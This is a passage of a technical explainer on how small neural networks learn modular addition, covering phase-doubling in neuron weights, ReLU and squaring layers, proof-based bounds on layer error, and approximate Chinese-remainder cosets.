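To check whether training finds this formula, Gromov computed φ_a + φ_b − ψ for the neurons of trained networks. The values clustered sharply around zero, more so with AdamW, a widely used training method, than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks also reached full accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs. Gromov's explanation is that training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do.

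Swaroop found the rule in ReLU networks with 256 neurons. Among neurons with clearly periodic weights, the correlation between ψ and φ_a + φ_b was 0.9986. The incoming weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than cosines, and the rule applies only to the main Fourier component of these weights. When Swaroop replaced the construction's incoming cosines with square waves, accuracy rose with ReLU and fell with squaring, so square waves may suit ReLU better.

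The phases seem to hold most of the algorithm. Swaroop trained some networks on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong, and the networks got only 0.40% of the unseen pairs right. Swaroop then read off each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced its input weights with perfect square waves and its output weights with perfect cosine waves. Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to 95.8%.

Morwani and colleagues (2023) also proved a theorem about squaring networks, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates. If a network has at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons and its weights achieve the largest margin over all pairs that is possible under a limit on their size, then every neuron has a single frequency and satisfies ψ = φ_a + φ_b, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The theorem uses a measure of weight size that ordinary training doesn't use.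 It shows that the rule is optimal in one precise sense, but not that training must arrive at it.

The unwanted waves remain in such networks. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, trained 512 squaring neurons for p = 29 and analysed how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The 56 strongest patterns in the response matched the waves in a alone and in b alone, and the next 56 matched those in a + b and a − b. Lin attributes the correct answer to the matched phases of one combination and says the rest cancel on average.

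### One shared phase

Many networks look up a and b in the same embedding, rather than giving them separate weights, and add the results. Each neuron therefore applies the same wave to both numbers, so φ_a and φ_b are a single phase φ, and Gromov's rule becomes ψ = 2φ. This is the previously unexplained doubling in the weights of the 44 irregular neurons plotted earlier.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by He, Wang and colleagues, works out what follows. Take a neuron whose incoming and outgoing waves both have height 1. By the sum-to-product identity its pre-activation is

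cos(ω_k·a + φ) + cos(ω_k·b + φ) = 2cos(ω_k(a − b)/2)·cos(ω_k(a + b)/2 + φ).

Since cos² t = ½ + ½cos 2t, squaring this gives

2cos²(ω_k(a − b)/2)·[1 + cos(ω_k(a + b) + 2φ)].

The half-angle has doubled, and the phase has doubled with it. Multiplying by the outgoing weight cos(ω_k·c + 2φ) gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of c:

cos²(ω_k(a − b)/2)·[cos ω_k(a + b − c) + 2cos(ω_k·c + 2φ) + cos(ω_k(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

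The first wave in the brackets is the signal. It has no phase because the outgoing weight and the squared neuron both have phase 2φ, which cancels. If the output phase differed from 2φ by δ, the signal would shift by δ and its value at the correct answer would fall from 1 to cos δ. On average, a neuron a quarter-turn off adds nothing to the correct answer's score, and a neuron half a turn off lowers it.

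The factor in front is the square of the pizza's factor, so opposite pairs again produce no signal. Squaring gives the doubled angle exactly, because cos² t − sin² t = cos 2t, whereas the pizza can only approximate it.

A single neuron computes the answer poorly because it raises the scores of the same candidates whatever a and b are. Its squared value is never negative and multiplies the fixed wave cos(ω_k·c + 2φ), so a and b determine only how much those scores rise. The neuron is most active when the midpoint of a and b lies along the direction −φ or directly opposite, and its outgoing wave peaks at twice that angle, −2φ. He et al. describe the combined computation as a majority vote among neurons with different phases.

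Three neurons are enough to cancel the two unwanted waves at one frequency. Give them the phases 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3, a third of a turn apart. The values of 2φ are then also a third of a turn apart, in a different order, and so are the values of 4φ. Three equal waves spaced this way add up to zero at every point. The total is

3cos²(ω_k(a − b)/2)·cos ω_k(a + b − c).

Two neurons can't cancel both waves. To cancel the wave with 2φ, their phases must differ by a quarter-turn or three quarters of a turn, but then their values of 4φ coincide and the wave with 4φ doubles. Four neurons at quarter-turns fail for the same reason. Their phases are evenly spaced, but the values of 2φ and 4φ must both balance, and the values of 4φ still coincide.

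### A network of nine neurons

For p = 7 there are three different frequencies, so using three phases for each gives nine neurons. Let a = 2 and b = 4, so the correct answer is 6.

At frequency 1, the neuron with phase 0 has a pre-activation of −1.123, which squares to 1.262. Its outgoing weight to the logit for c = 6 is 0.623, so it adds 0.787 to that logit. The neuron with phase 2π/3 has a pre-activation of only 0.093 and subtracts 0.009. The neuron with phase 4π/3 has a pre-activation of 1.030 and adds 0.388. Together, the three neurons add 1.166, which matches the formula's value of 3cos²(2π/7).

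The totals for every frequency and candidate, to three decimals, are:

| Neurons | c = 6 | c = 1 or 4 | c = 0 or 5 | c = 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.166 | −0.260 | 0.727 | −1.051 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.149 | −0.134 | −0.033 | 0.093 |
| Frequency 3 | 2.435 | 1.518 | −2.194 | −0.542 |
| Logit | 3.75 | 1.125 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The correct answer's logit is 2.625 higher than the next highest. Frequency 2 contributes little, because 2 and 4 are nearly opposite on its circle, 206 degrees apart. The logits give the correct answer a probability of about 86%. Doubling every weight would multiply all the logits by eight and raise that probability to nearly 100%.

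### Why 2a and 2b score too high

The second-highest logits are at c = 4, which is 2a, and c = 1, which is 2b = 8 mod 7. They come from the u² and v² terms in (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v². The product uv multiplies a wave of a by a wave of b, which gives a wave in a + b. In the same way, u² gives a wave in a + a, and v² gives a wave in b + b. Because the square contains uv twice but u² and v² only once, each of these false peaks is half as tall as the true one. In the example, the true peak rises 5.25 above the common level of −1.5, and the false ones rise 2.625.

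Gromov's network mostly avoids this problem because the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c largely cancel when summed over neurons. Their phases in the table of nine waves are φ_a − φ_b and φ_b − φ_a, which vary at random from neuron to neuron. If the two inputs share a phase, these differences are zero in every neuron, and the false peaks add up just as the true one does. The cancellation is imperfect even with separate phases, and Gromov found weak peaks at 2a and 2b in the output of the constructed network.

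Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues states the result for any odd prime p. Suppose that every frequency has exactly N neurons, that the phases within each frequency balance, and that every neuron has the same strength s, the squared height of its incoming wave times the height of its outgoing one. (The paper prints the square on the other height, a slip that does not affect the argument.) The logit of c is then

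(sN/2)·(−1 + p/2 if c = a + b, + p/4 if c = 2a, + p/4 if c = 2b),

with all sums taken mod p. The proof adds up the waves over all frequencies. The sum of cos(ω_k·z) over the (p − 1)/2 frequencies is (p − 1)/2 when z is a multiple of p and −½ otherwise, so each family of waves collapses into a single spike on a flat floor. With s = 1, N = 3 and p = 7, the formula gives the logits 3.75, 1.125 and −1.5 of the example.

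When a and b differ, the network's output for the correct answer is higher than the false peaks by sNp/8. When a = b, the three spikes coincide and the margin is even larger. The correct answer therefore always has the highest output, and larger weights can bring its probability as close to 1 as desired.

A network can also remove the false peaks without any extra multiplication. The waves in 2a − c depend on a and c alone, and those in 2b − c on b and c alone, so a purely additive path can subtract them. The accompanying pizzas of Zhong and colleagues amount to such a subtraction. By the product-to-sum identity, their contribution to the score of c equals

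−½cos ω_k(2a − c) − ½cos ω_k(2b − c).

In a squaring network, the right amount of this term would remove the false peaks. The nine-neuron network's logits would then be 4.5 at the correct answer and −0.75 everywhere else, doubling the correct answer's lead.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses this subtraction in a network built by hand from ReLU neurons. Writing C₁ for the sum of the two cosines, S₁ for the sum of the two sines and C₂ for the sum of the cosines of the doubled angles, it computes

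cos(ω_k(a + b)) = ½(C₁² − S₁² − C₂).

Eight ReLU neurons approximate each square with straight segments, with an error of at most 1/49. The sine needs two more squares, and four more neurons carry the doubled waves, for a total of 36 neurons per frequency. With enough neurons, ReLU can approximate squaring as closely as one likes. Trained networks use far fewer neurons per frequency because they don't need an accurate square.

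### Why only the even half matters

A symmetry of the weights shows what they do need. If a neuron's input phase φ turns by half a circle, the incoming wave changes sign, so the pre-activation changes from x to −x. The output phase is twice the input phase, so it turns by a full circle and returns to where it started. Two neurons whose input phases differ by half a circle therefore have opposite pre-activations and identical outgoing weights.

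Any function is the sum of an even part, which has the same value at x and −x, and an odd part, which changes sign. When the network adds the outputs of two neurons with opposite inputs, their odd parts cancel and their even parts double. If the phases at each frequency are spread evenly, almost every neuron has a partner with nearly the opposite input, and only the even part of the nonlinear function reaches the logits.

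Squaring is entirely even. Of ReLU's two halves, |x|/2 is even and x/2 is odd. The linear half couldn't give the correct answer a lead in any case, and with balanced phases it does no harm either. (The nine-neuron network contains no opposite pairs, so with ReLU it would need nine more neurons to make the linear half cancel.)

He and colleagues tested this on a trained network. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs for p = 23, left the weights alone and replaced ReLU with other functions:

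| Function | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as in training | 1.000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Absolute value | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| x² | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 1.000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| x⁸ | 1.000 | 0.051 |
| eˣ | 1.000 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x | 0.041 | 4.246 |
| x³ | 0.036 | 3.891 |

With x or x³ the network did no better than guessing, which would get 4.3% of the pairs right. Its loss was higher than 3.14, the loss of a network that gives every answer the same probability. The function eˣ has an odd part as well as an even one, and the odd part didn't disturb the answers.

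The proof about additive scores predicts the result for x. The result for x³ is more informative, because cubing does multiply the inputs. The expansion of (u + v)³ contains the products 3u²v and 3uv², but the outgoing weights, with their doubled phases, cancel them. So the test shows which part of the function these particular weights use, not whether a network with cubic neurons could learn the task. For example, these networks have no biases, and adding 1 to the pre-activation would turn x³ into x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1, which has an even part.

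The proof assumes a squaring activation, but the network was trained with ReLU. The test connects the two by showing that the network still gives the correct answer for every pair when squaring replaces ReLU and the learned weights are kept. It does not measure generalisation, because the network had seen every pair in training.

### How idealised the proof is

Proposition 4.2 also assumes perfect cosines, output phases of exactly 2φ, equal strengths, the same number of neurons at every frequency, and phases that balance exactly. The network in the swap test comes close to meeting these conditions. All 11 frequencies appear, the strengths are similar, and within each frequency group the averages of the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ are all near zero. It can't meet them exactly, if only because 512 neurons do not divide evenly among 11 frequencies.

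He and colleagues also tested the assumptions by building networks of 128 neurons with a fixed strength and relaxing one condition at a time. With all the frequencies and phases, the loss was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. It was 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ with eight frequencies, 0.029 with four and 1.64 with only one. The proposition therefore does not cover a network that uses a handful of frequencies, such as the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. The formula for a single frequency still applies to any group of squaring neurons with balanced phases, but the network's output loses its flat floor because a few waves do not add up to a clean spike.

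When the phases covered only part of the circle, from 0 to 0.4π, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing. It fell to 0.002 for a range of 0.8π and to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for 1.2π, but rose to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for 1.6π. The doubled phases probably explain this rise. When φ covers half the circle, 2φ covers all of it, and a wider range covers some directions twice. The unwanted wave with 2φ is therefore larger on average for a range of 1.6π than for 1.2π, though it averages to zero when φ covers exactly half the circle or all of it.

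Squaring is the assumption furthest from practice. In experiments by He and colleagues, training with squaring was often unstable because a few neurons that happened to start with well-aligned phases outgrew the others. Gromov and Lin trained squaring networks to full accuracy, but they used squared error as the loss, whereas He and colleagues used the logarithmic loss that is standard for choosing among answers. ReLU also produces waves that squaring does not. The square of cos t is a constant plus a wave in 2t, while |cos t| also contains smaller waves in 4t, 6t and every higher even multiple of t, which the formulas above leave out.

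## How does a ReLU layer do it, and can the explanation be proved?

Squaring a cosine gives a constant plus one wave of double the frequency. ReLU instead replaces the cosine's negative values with zero, which gives a sum of infinitely many waves. Yip and colleagues worked out what happens to these waves in a trained network, then tried to prove that their explanation was correct.

Their main example is a transformer for p = 59 with 512 ReLU neurons. They fixed its attention weights at ½ for both a and b, so each neuron's pre-activation is the average of a function of a and the same function of b. They trained it on 80% of the pairs until it answered all 3,481 pairs correctly. Its key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22.

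### Regularities in the weights

Each neuron has one main frequency. For most neurons, this frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and over 98% of the variance in the outgoing weights. The main frequency is almost always the same for both.

The phases follow the doubling rule ψ = 2φ closely. At frequency 12, a straight line fits the relation with an R² above 0.99.

The input phases of the neurons that share a frequency cover the whole circle. Yip and colleagues call the phases roughly uniform, which is fair for the circle as a whole, but the gaps between neighbouring phases are no more regular than chance would make them. At frequency 12, the gaps average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and their standard deviation is 0.049. If we drew 116 phases independently and uniformly at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would also be about equal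 to their mean.

### From a sum over neurons to an integral

Take a neuron of frequency k whose incoming wave has height 1. By the sum-to-product identity, its pre-activation is

½cos(ω_k·a + φ) + ½cos(ω_k·b + φ) = cos(ω_k(a − b)/2)·cos(ω_k(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor on the right is the pizza's factor, and it is the same for every neuron of this frequency. If it is positive, we can move it outside the ReLU, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If it is negative, we can move its absolute value outside and shift φ by half a circle to absorb the minus sign. The outgoing wave depends on 2φ, so this shift doesn't affect it. As long as the phases cover the circle evenly, the total over all neurons is the same in both cases.

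Apart from this common factor, each neuron multiplies ReLU[cos(ω_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] by its outgoing weight cos(ω_k·c + 2φ), and the network adds up the products. With more and more neurons spread evenly round the circle, the sum approaches an integral over φ, up to a constant. Yip and colleagues show that

∫ ReLU[cos(ω_k(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(ω_k·c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(ω_k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. They evaluate the integral with the product-to-sum identity. A Fourier series gives the same result and also shows where the extra waves go. Write θ for the angle inside the ReLU. Then

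ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ − (2/15π)cos 4θ + (2/35π)cos 6θ − …

The term ½cos θ comes from the linear half of ReLU, and the other terms come from the absolute value. In terms of θ, the outgoing weight is cos(2θ − ω_k(a + b − c)), a wave that completes two cycles as θ goes around the circle once. The product of two waves with different numbers of cycles integrates to zero over the full circle, so only the cos 2θ term contributes to the integral. The product of cos 2θ and the outgoing weight integrates to π·cos(ω_k(a + b − c)), and multiplying by the term's coefficient, 2/(3π), gives the factor of ⅔.

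The doubled output phase therefore works as a filter. ReLU produces waves of many frequencies, and the outgoing weights are tuned to the one with the doubled angle. With the common factor restored, the neurons of frequency k add

⅔·|cos(ω_k(a − b)/2)|·cos(ω_k(a + b − c))

to the logit of c, which is the pizza formula. In the limit of many neurons the doubling is exact, whereas the rule |cos t| − |sin t| can be off by as much as 0.17.

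The filter also works for other functions, provided that their output contains the doubled wave with a positive sign. This explains the results of the swaps that He and colleagues made in their trained network. The functions |cos θ|, cos²θ, cos⁴θ and e^(cos θ) all contain a positive amount of cos 2θ, but cos θ and cos³θ contain none. Jason Gross, who co-wrote Yip's paper, makes the same point in an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, saying that the argument hardly depends on the nonlinear function because everything except the sign of one integral follows from a symmetry. Changing a + b and the candidate c by the same amount only shifts the curve round the circle. Because the curve is periodic, the shift doesn't change the area under it, so the area depends only on a + b − c.

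### Each neuron as a rectangle

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Yip and colleagues interpret the layer as using the schoolbook method of approximating the area under a curve with a row of thin rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

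Five neurons are enough to see this work. Let their phases be 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, so that each rectangle is 72 degrees, or 1.257 radians, wide. For the meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours, the common factor has size 0.259 and the angle inside the ReLU is 15 degrees plus the neuron's phase. For the candidate c = 1 the rectangles are:

| Phase | ReLU output | Outgoing weight | Area |
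|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.966 | 0.866 | 1.051 |
| 72° | 0.052 | −0.995 | −0.065 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | −0.208 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.545 | −0.407 | −0.278 |

The areas add up to 0.708, compared with 0.667 for the integral. The neighbouring candidates 12 and 2 get 0.607 and 0.618, so the correct answer has the highest total. The common factor scales all the totals equally. For other sums, the total for the correct answer is between 6% below the integral and 11% above it.

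The Fourier series also shows where the error of a finite layer comes from. The wave in nθ leaves an error that depends on how well the waves in (n − 2)φ and (n + 2)φ cancel across the neurons. The higher waves are weak. The one in 4θ is a fifth as tall as the one in 2θ, and the one in 6θ is about a twelfth as tall. So the phases can be unevenly spaced as long as they balance in the first few multiples of φ. He and colleagues found this kind of balance in their network.

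Yip and colleagues measured the trained layer's error over all possible sums and found that it was between 3% and 5% of the average size of the integral. With 116 equally strong neurons at random phases, we would expect an error of roughly 30%. The trained network's gaps look random, but it is much more accurate than this, presumably because training adjusted the neurons' strengths together with their phases.

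### Proofs as a test of explanations

The 3% to 5% figure comes from brute force, the method that Yip and colleagues had criticised in earlier work. They wanted a guarantee that follows from the weights. They adopted the standard that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues set in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which is to judge an explanation of a network by the proof it makes possible.

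Such a proof has two parts:

- a program that reads the network's weights and computes a number;
- an argument on paper that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy.

The argument is short, so the length of the proof is effectively the running time of the program. One valid program runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time and requires no understanding. Another always returns zero, which is valid and instant but useless. A good explanation lets a short computation return a high number. Only the time to check the proof counts, not the time researchers spend finding it.

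Interpretability researchers usually test how much an unexplained part matters by replacing it with zero or an average value. A proof must assume that the part takes the worst possible value, because the explanation gives no grounds for assuming a better one.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Brute force took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the true average accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that analysed the paths through the network separately took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95%. Proofs that used more of the explanation took 2²¹ to 2²² operations and guaranteed 61% to 70%. In the interview with Filan, Gross says brute force takes about a minute for four numbers, but for 20 numbers it would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4.

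*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof. The standard is demanding, and a low score may mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that it is right but the mathematics needed to turn it into a bound is missing.

The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no feed-forward layer. Gross tells Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network have since turned out to be the hardest to compress into a short proof. Yip and colleagues adapted the method to one such part, bounding the error of the integral rather than the accuracy of the network.

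### Bounding the error of the layer

Yip and colleagues bound the error using the curve's maximum slope. The proof deals with the absolute-value half of ReLU, since the linear half of the main wave integrates to zero. The curve is then |cos(ω_k(a + b)/2 + φ)|·cos(ω_k·c + 2φ), and its slope never exceeds 2. Each rectangle has the curve's height at a neuron's phase φ_i, so at a distance d from φ_i it differs from the curve by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum errors over all the rectangles bounds the total error. They then add an allowance for neurons whose output phase is not exactly 2φ_i.

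This calculation doesn't involve a, b or c, so once the phases and strengths are known, a single pass through the neurons gives an error bound that holds for every pair of inputs and every candidate answer.

Yip and colleagues state the errors as fractions of the average size of the integral. Assuming that the layer contributes nothing at this frequency would give an error of 1, so a bound is informative only if it is below 1.

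| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are informative, but they are 14 to 16 times as large as the actual errors at three of the frequencies and 11 times as large at the fourth. Without splitting ReLU into halves, the integral is only half as large, with an average size of 0.42, and the bounds are 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34. The first bound is larger than the error from assuming that the layer contributes nothing, and the others are only slightly smaller.

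Much of the gap comes from the method and would remain in a perfect network. For 116 equally strong neurons with exactly even spacing, the true error would be less than 0.001, but the best bound from the slope argument would be about 0.1. The argument assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that errors never cancel. In reality, errors do cancel, because a rectangle that is too high on one side of its phase is usually too low on the other.

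Uneven phases make this worse. The proof lays the rectangles side by side in order of phase, so where neurons are crowded or sparse, a rectangle can end up some distance from the phase that sets its height. Yip and colleagues would prefer to centre each rectangle on its own phase and let the rectangles overlap, so that crowded regions partly make up for neighbouring sparse ones, but they did not know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

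Gross describes the same difficulty more generally in the interview. Networks contain many small, irregular numbers that happen to average out. This is easy to measure but hard to prove for the worst case without checking every combination. He suggests retraining networks to suppress this noise. He also favours replacing part of the proof with random sampling, which would give a bound that is probable rather than certain.

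The bounds are evidence for the explanation because they show that a few phases and strengths describe the layer well enough to limit its behaviour on inputs that nobody ran. They don't prove that the network adds correctly. They cover one frequency at a time and leave out the skip connection and the weaker waves in the neurons. Even without those omissions, an error of half the wave's average size could easily put a neighbouring answer ahead of the correct one. Running the network on all 3,481 pairs settles its accuracy in an instant.

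### How many networks fit

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's incoming weights had the same main frequency as its outgoing weights. This count excludes neurons whose largest component is a constant. In another 27 networks, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten of the 512 neurons, and in the remaining 24 they differed in ten or more.

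They ran the remaining tests only on the 100 networks without exceptions. In 78 of these, doubling the input phase predicted the output phase with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. Fifty-four passed the test for even spacing, which required the standard deviation of the gaps between phases to be smaller than their mean. Random phases would also pass this test about half the time, so this result is weak evidence that the phases are evenly spaced.

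The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total. At 295 of these (82%), the layer's actual error was below 0.1 in every version of the integral that Yip and colleagues checked. For those 295, the median bound was 47% of the average size of the integral, similar to the bounds in the main example, and 99% of the bounds were informative.

So the integral describes most of the frequencies in about two-thirds of the networks. Yip and colleagues conclude that it appears in most trained models, and these numbers support that, though not by a wide margin. A network with a few mismatched neurons may well work the same way, but testing this would require error measurements for the other 51 networks.

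### The weaker wave at twice the frequency

The integral leads to the pizza formula, but the logits of the main network fit the clock formula better, because most neurons also have a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. Neurons with main frequency 12 also have a wave at frequency 24, and neurons with main frequency 22 also have one at frequency 15, which is the same as 44 when p = 59. Across the other seeds, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one in about 84% of the neurons.

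The phase of the second wave is close to 2φ + π. If its height is h times that of the main wave, it adds

−h·cos(ω_k(a − b))·cos(ω_k(a + b) + 2φ)

to the pre-activation. This wave already contains the full angle ω_k(a + b) and the phase 2φ, so it matches the outgoing weight without any doubling. The linear half of ReLU simply passes half of it on, and the integral over φ comes to

−(π/2)·h·cos(ω_k(a − b))·cos(ω_k(a + b − c)).

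This matches, up to a constant, what the accompanying pizzas described by Zhong and colleagues contribute. Both shift some of the correct answer's lead from easy pairs to nearly opposite ones.

Yip and colleagues fitted both terms to the logits and found that the second was negative and roughly a quarter of the size of the first. The height of the wave in a + b − c is then proportional to

|cos(ω_k(a − b)/2)| − ¼cos(ω_k(a − b)),

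which ranges from 0.25 for opposite inputs to 0.75 for equal ones. In the pure pizza formula the height falls to 0, and in the clock formula it is constant. The narrower range explains why the clock formula fits the logits so well, although the neurons double angles and attention multiplies nothing.

By the two integrals, a second wave about a tenth as high as the main one is enough for this. It would account for about 1% of the variance in the pre-activation, so someone who kept only the main frequency of each neuron would discard it and conclude that the network was a pure pizza.

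Calculating the two contributions separately is exact for the linear half of ReLU but only approximate for the absolute-value half, because that half acts on the sum of both waves. Yip and colleagues therefore worked out the integral with both waves and a constant inside the ReLU. The result is still a wave in a + b − c, multiplied by a factor that depends only on a − b. The second wave changes how strongly the network favours an answer, but not which answer the resulting wave points to.

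### ReLU with independent phases

So far, a and b have shared one embedding, so each neuron has a single input phase. Gromov's construction uses separate weights for the two inputs, with independent phases φ_a and φ_b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves, as Swaroop does, that this construction also works with ReLU, and its proof shows that the factor in the pizza algorithm disappears.

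Write α = ω_k·a + φ_a and β = ω_k·b + φ_b. The pre-activation is

cos α + cos β = 2cos((α + β)/2)·cos((α − β)/2),

and the outgoing weight, with output phase φ_a + φ_b, is cos(α + β − ω_k(a + b − c)). Because the two phases are independent and uniform, the half-sum and the half-difference of α and β can be averaged separately. Averaging over the half-difference replaces |cos((α − β)/2)| with the constant 2/π. Averaging over the half-sum is the same filtering as before and keeps only the doubled wave. On average a neuron adds

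(4/3π²)·cos(ω_k(a + b − c))

to the logit of c. At the correct answer this is 0.135, the value that Swaroop also calculated.

With a shared phase, a − b affects every neuron of a given frequency in the same way, so none of them gets a signal from a pair that is opposite on the circle. The pizza's weak pairs therefore result from the shared embedding. With independent phases, the half-difference includes (φ_a − φ_b)/2, which varies from neuron to neuron. A pair that cancels in one neuron produces a strong signal in another, and the total is equally high for every pair. A layer whose neurons only add their inputs can therefore produce the clock's logits without a second wave or multiplication in attention.

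The proof holds in the limit of many neurons, and its guarantee for a finite layer is very loose. For p = 113, a layer needs more than about nine billion neurons before the proof guarantees even a positive probability of answering a given pair correctly. The number is this large mostly because the proof allows any choice of frequencies, even the same one for every neuron, in which case the highest-scoring wrong answer scores almost as high as the correct one. If the neurons are spread equally over all the frequencies, the same argument requires about 21,000. In Swaroop's experiments with p = 97, a layer of 192 neurons was enough to get most pairs right.

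Wang and colleagues also trained networks of this kind with ReLU and found that φ_a + φ_b and ψ came to agree during training. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function with no even part, did very poorly on unseen pairs. Networks with ReLU or squaring did well if the weight decay was suitable.

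## Do all networks trained on modular addition use the same nonlinear step?

The networks described so far differ in whether they have attention, whether they apply one phase to both inputs or two, and which formula fits their logits. McCracken and colleagues claim that they all follow one scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In this scheme, the first-layer neurons have the single-frequency weights of Gromov's construction, and a few frequencies together identify the answer. Their paper adds a claim about how widely such neurons occur and an account of what the neurons detect.

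### Cosets, exact and approximate

The Chinese remainder theorem lets us replace one large modular sum with several small ones. On a 12-hour clock, we can add the remainders mod 3 and mod 4 separately, because no two hours from 0 to 11 have the same pair of remainders. For 10 + 3, the remainders mod 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders mod 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 mod 4. The only hour with remainder 1 in both cases is 1, so the answer is 1.

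A wave's value can indicate such a remainder. With p = 12 and frequency 3, each hour turns the angle by 90 degrees, so the cosine is 1 at hours 0, 4 and 8, −1 at 2, 6 and 10, and 0 at the odd hours. Hours 0, 4 and 8 form a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder mod 4.

A prime modulus has no smaller remainders to read. With p = 13 and frequency 3, every number has its own angle, but some of the angles are close together. A step of 4 turns the angle by twelve thirteenths of a circle, which is the same as one thirteenth backwards. Starting from 0, the cosine falls gradually with each step of 4 in either direction:

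| Steps from 0 | Numbers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 and 9 | 0.885 |
| 2 | 8 and 5 | 0.568 |
| 3 | 12 and 1 | 0.121 |

At the other six numbers it is negative. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as the numbers we reach from a starting point by taking some number of these steps in each direction. The seven numbers in the table are one example. When the frequency shares a factor with the modulus, as 3 does with 12, the steps lead from one exact coset to the next.

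They then prove that a first-layer neuron activates on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. This result is weaker than it sounds because the definition allows enough steps to cover the whole circle, and they acknowledge in the appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. A weakly active neuron can also lower the output for the correct answer. In the example with p = 13, a neuron with all its phases at zero has a pre-activation of 0.24 when a = b = 12, so it is active, but its outgoing weight to the correct answer, 11, is −0.97. The coset description is accurate for inputs near the neuron's peaks. The scheme's content comes from the evidence that trained neurons are sinusoidal.

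### How far the pattern extends

McCracken and colleagues trained feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four hidden layers, and gave the transformers either constant or learned attention. For p = 59, they trained 500 one-hidden-layer networks per architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons. The sum of one wave in a and one wave in b fit most neurons' pre-activations well, and the fit improved as the layers got wider. Second frequencies appeared mainly in the narrower layers. The weaker second wave that Yip and colleagues found in a layer of 512 neurons may therefore matter less in wider layers.

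They also replaced the neurons with their fitted waves and checked whether the network still answered every pair correctly. They repeated this for ten learning rates and more than a dozen strengths of weight decay, with ten random seeds for each combination. For much of this range, sums of waves in a and waves in b could replace the neurons in every layer of the feed-forward networks. In transformers, such sums could replace only the first layer's neurons. Later layers also needed waves in a + b, unsurprisingly, because the first layer has already multiplied.

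The architecture affects how many frequencies a network uses. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer that read one-hot vectors directly learn all of them. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Their work also addresses the many networks with non-circular embeddings, which Zhong and colleagues had set aside. In a network for p = 91, McCracken and colleagues plotted the embedding's principal components against each other in pairs. Two components of the same frequency gave a circle, and two of different frequencies gave a more complicated curve. At least some of the odd shapes therefore come from plotting components of different circles against each other.

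The comparison with exact remainders is less well supported. For p = 66 (2 × 3 × 11), the networks used frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others, which McCracken and colleagues call strong evidence that networks try to imitate the Chinese remainder theorem. For p = 91 (7 × 13), they trained 100,000 feed-forward networks and found every frequency about equally often, just as for the prime 89. They cite this result as their reason for generalising from exact cosets to approximate ones. Their scheme is consistent with both results but does not predict either of them.

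Some neurons also combine waves of several frequencies. In about a quarter of the networks for p = 91, some neurons combined a frequency with its multiples, such as 7, 14 and 21. McCracken and colleagues examined one network closely and could delete a whole group of four such neurons with little loss of accuracy.

### How many frequencies are enough?

If a network doesn't need exact remainders, it can choose its frequencies almost at random, and the number it needs turns out to be small. Suppose that m randomly chosen frequencies each add cos(ω_k(a + b − c)) to the score of c. The correct answer then scores m. Write n for the modulus, because p is easy to confuse with the ρ in the formula. McCracken and colleagues derive that if

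m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm.

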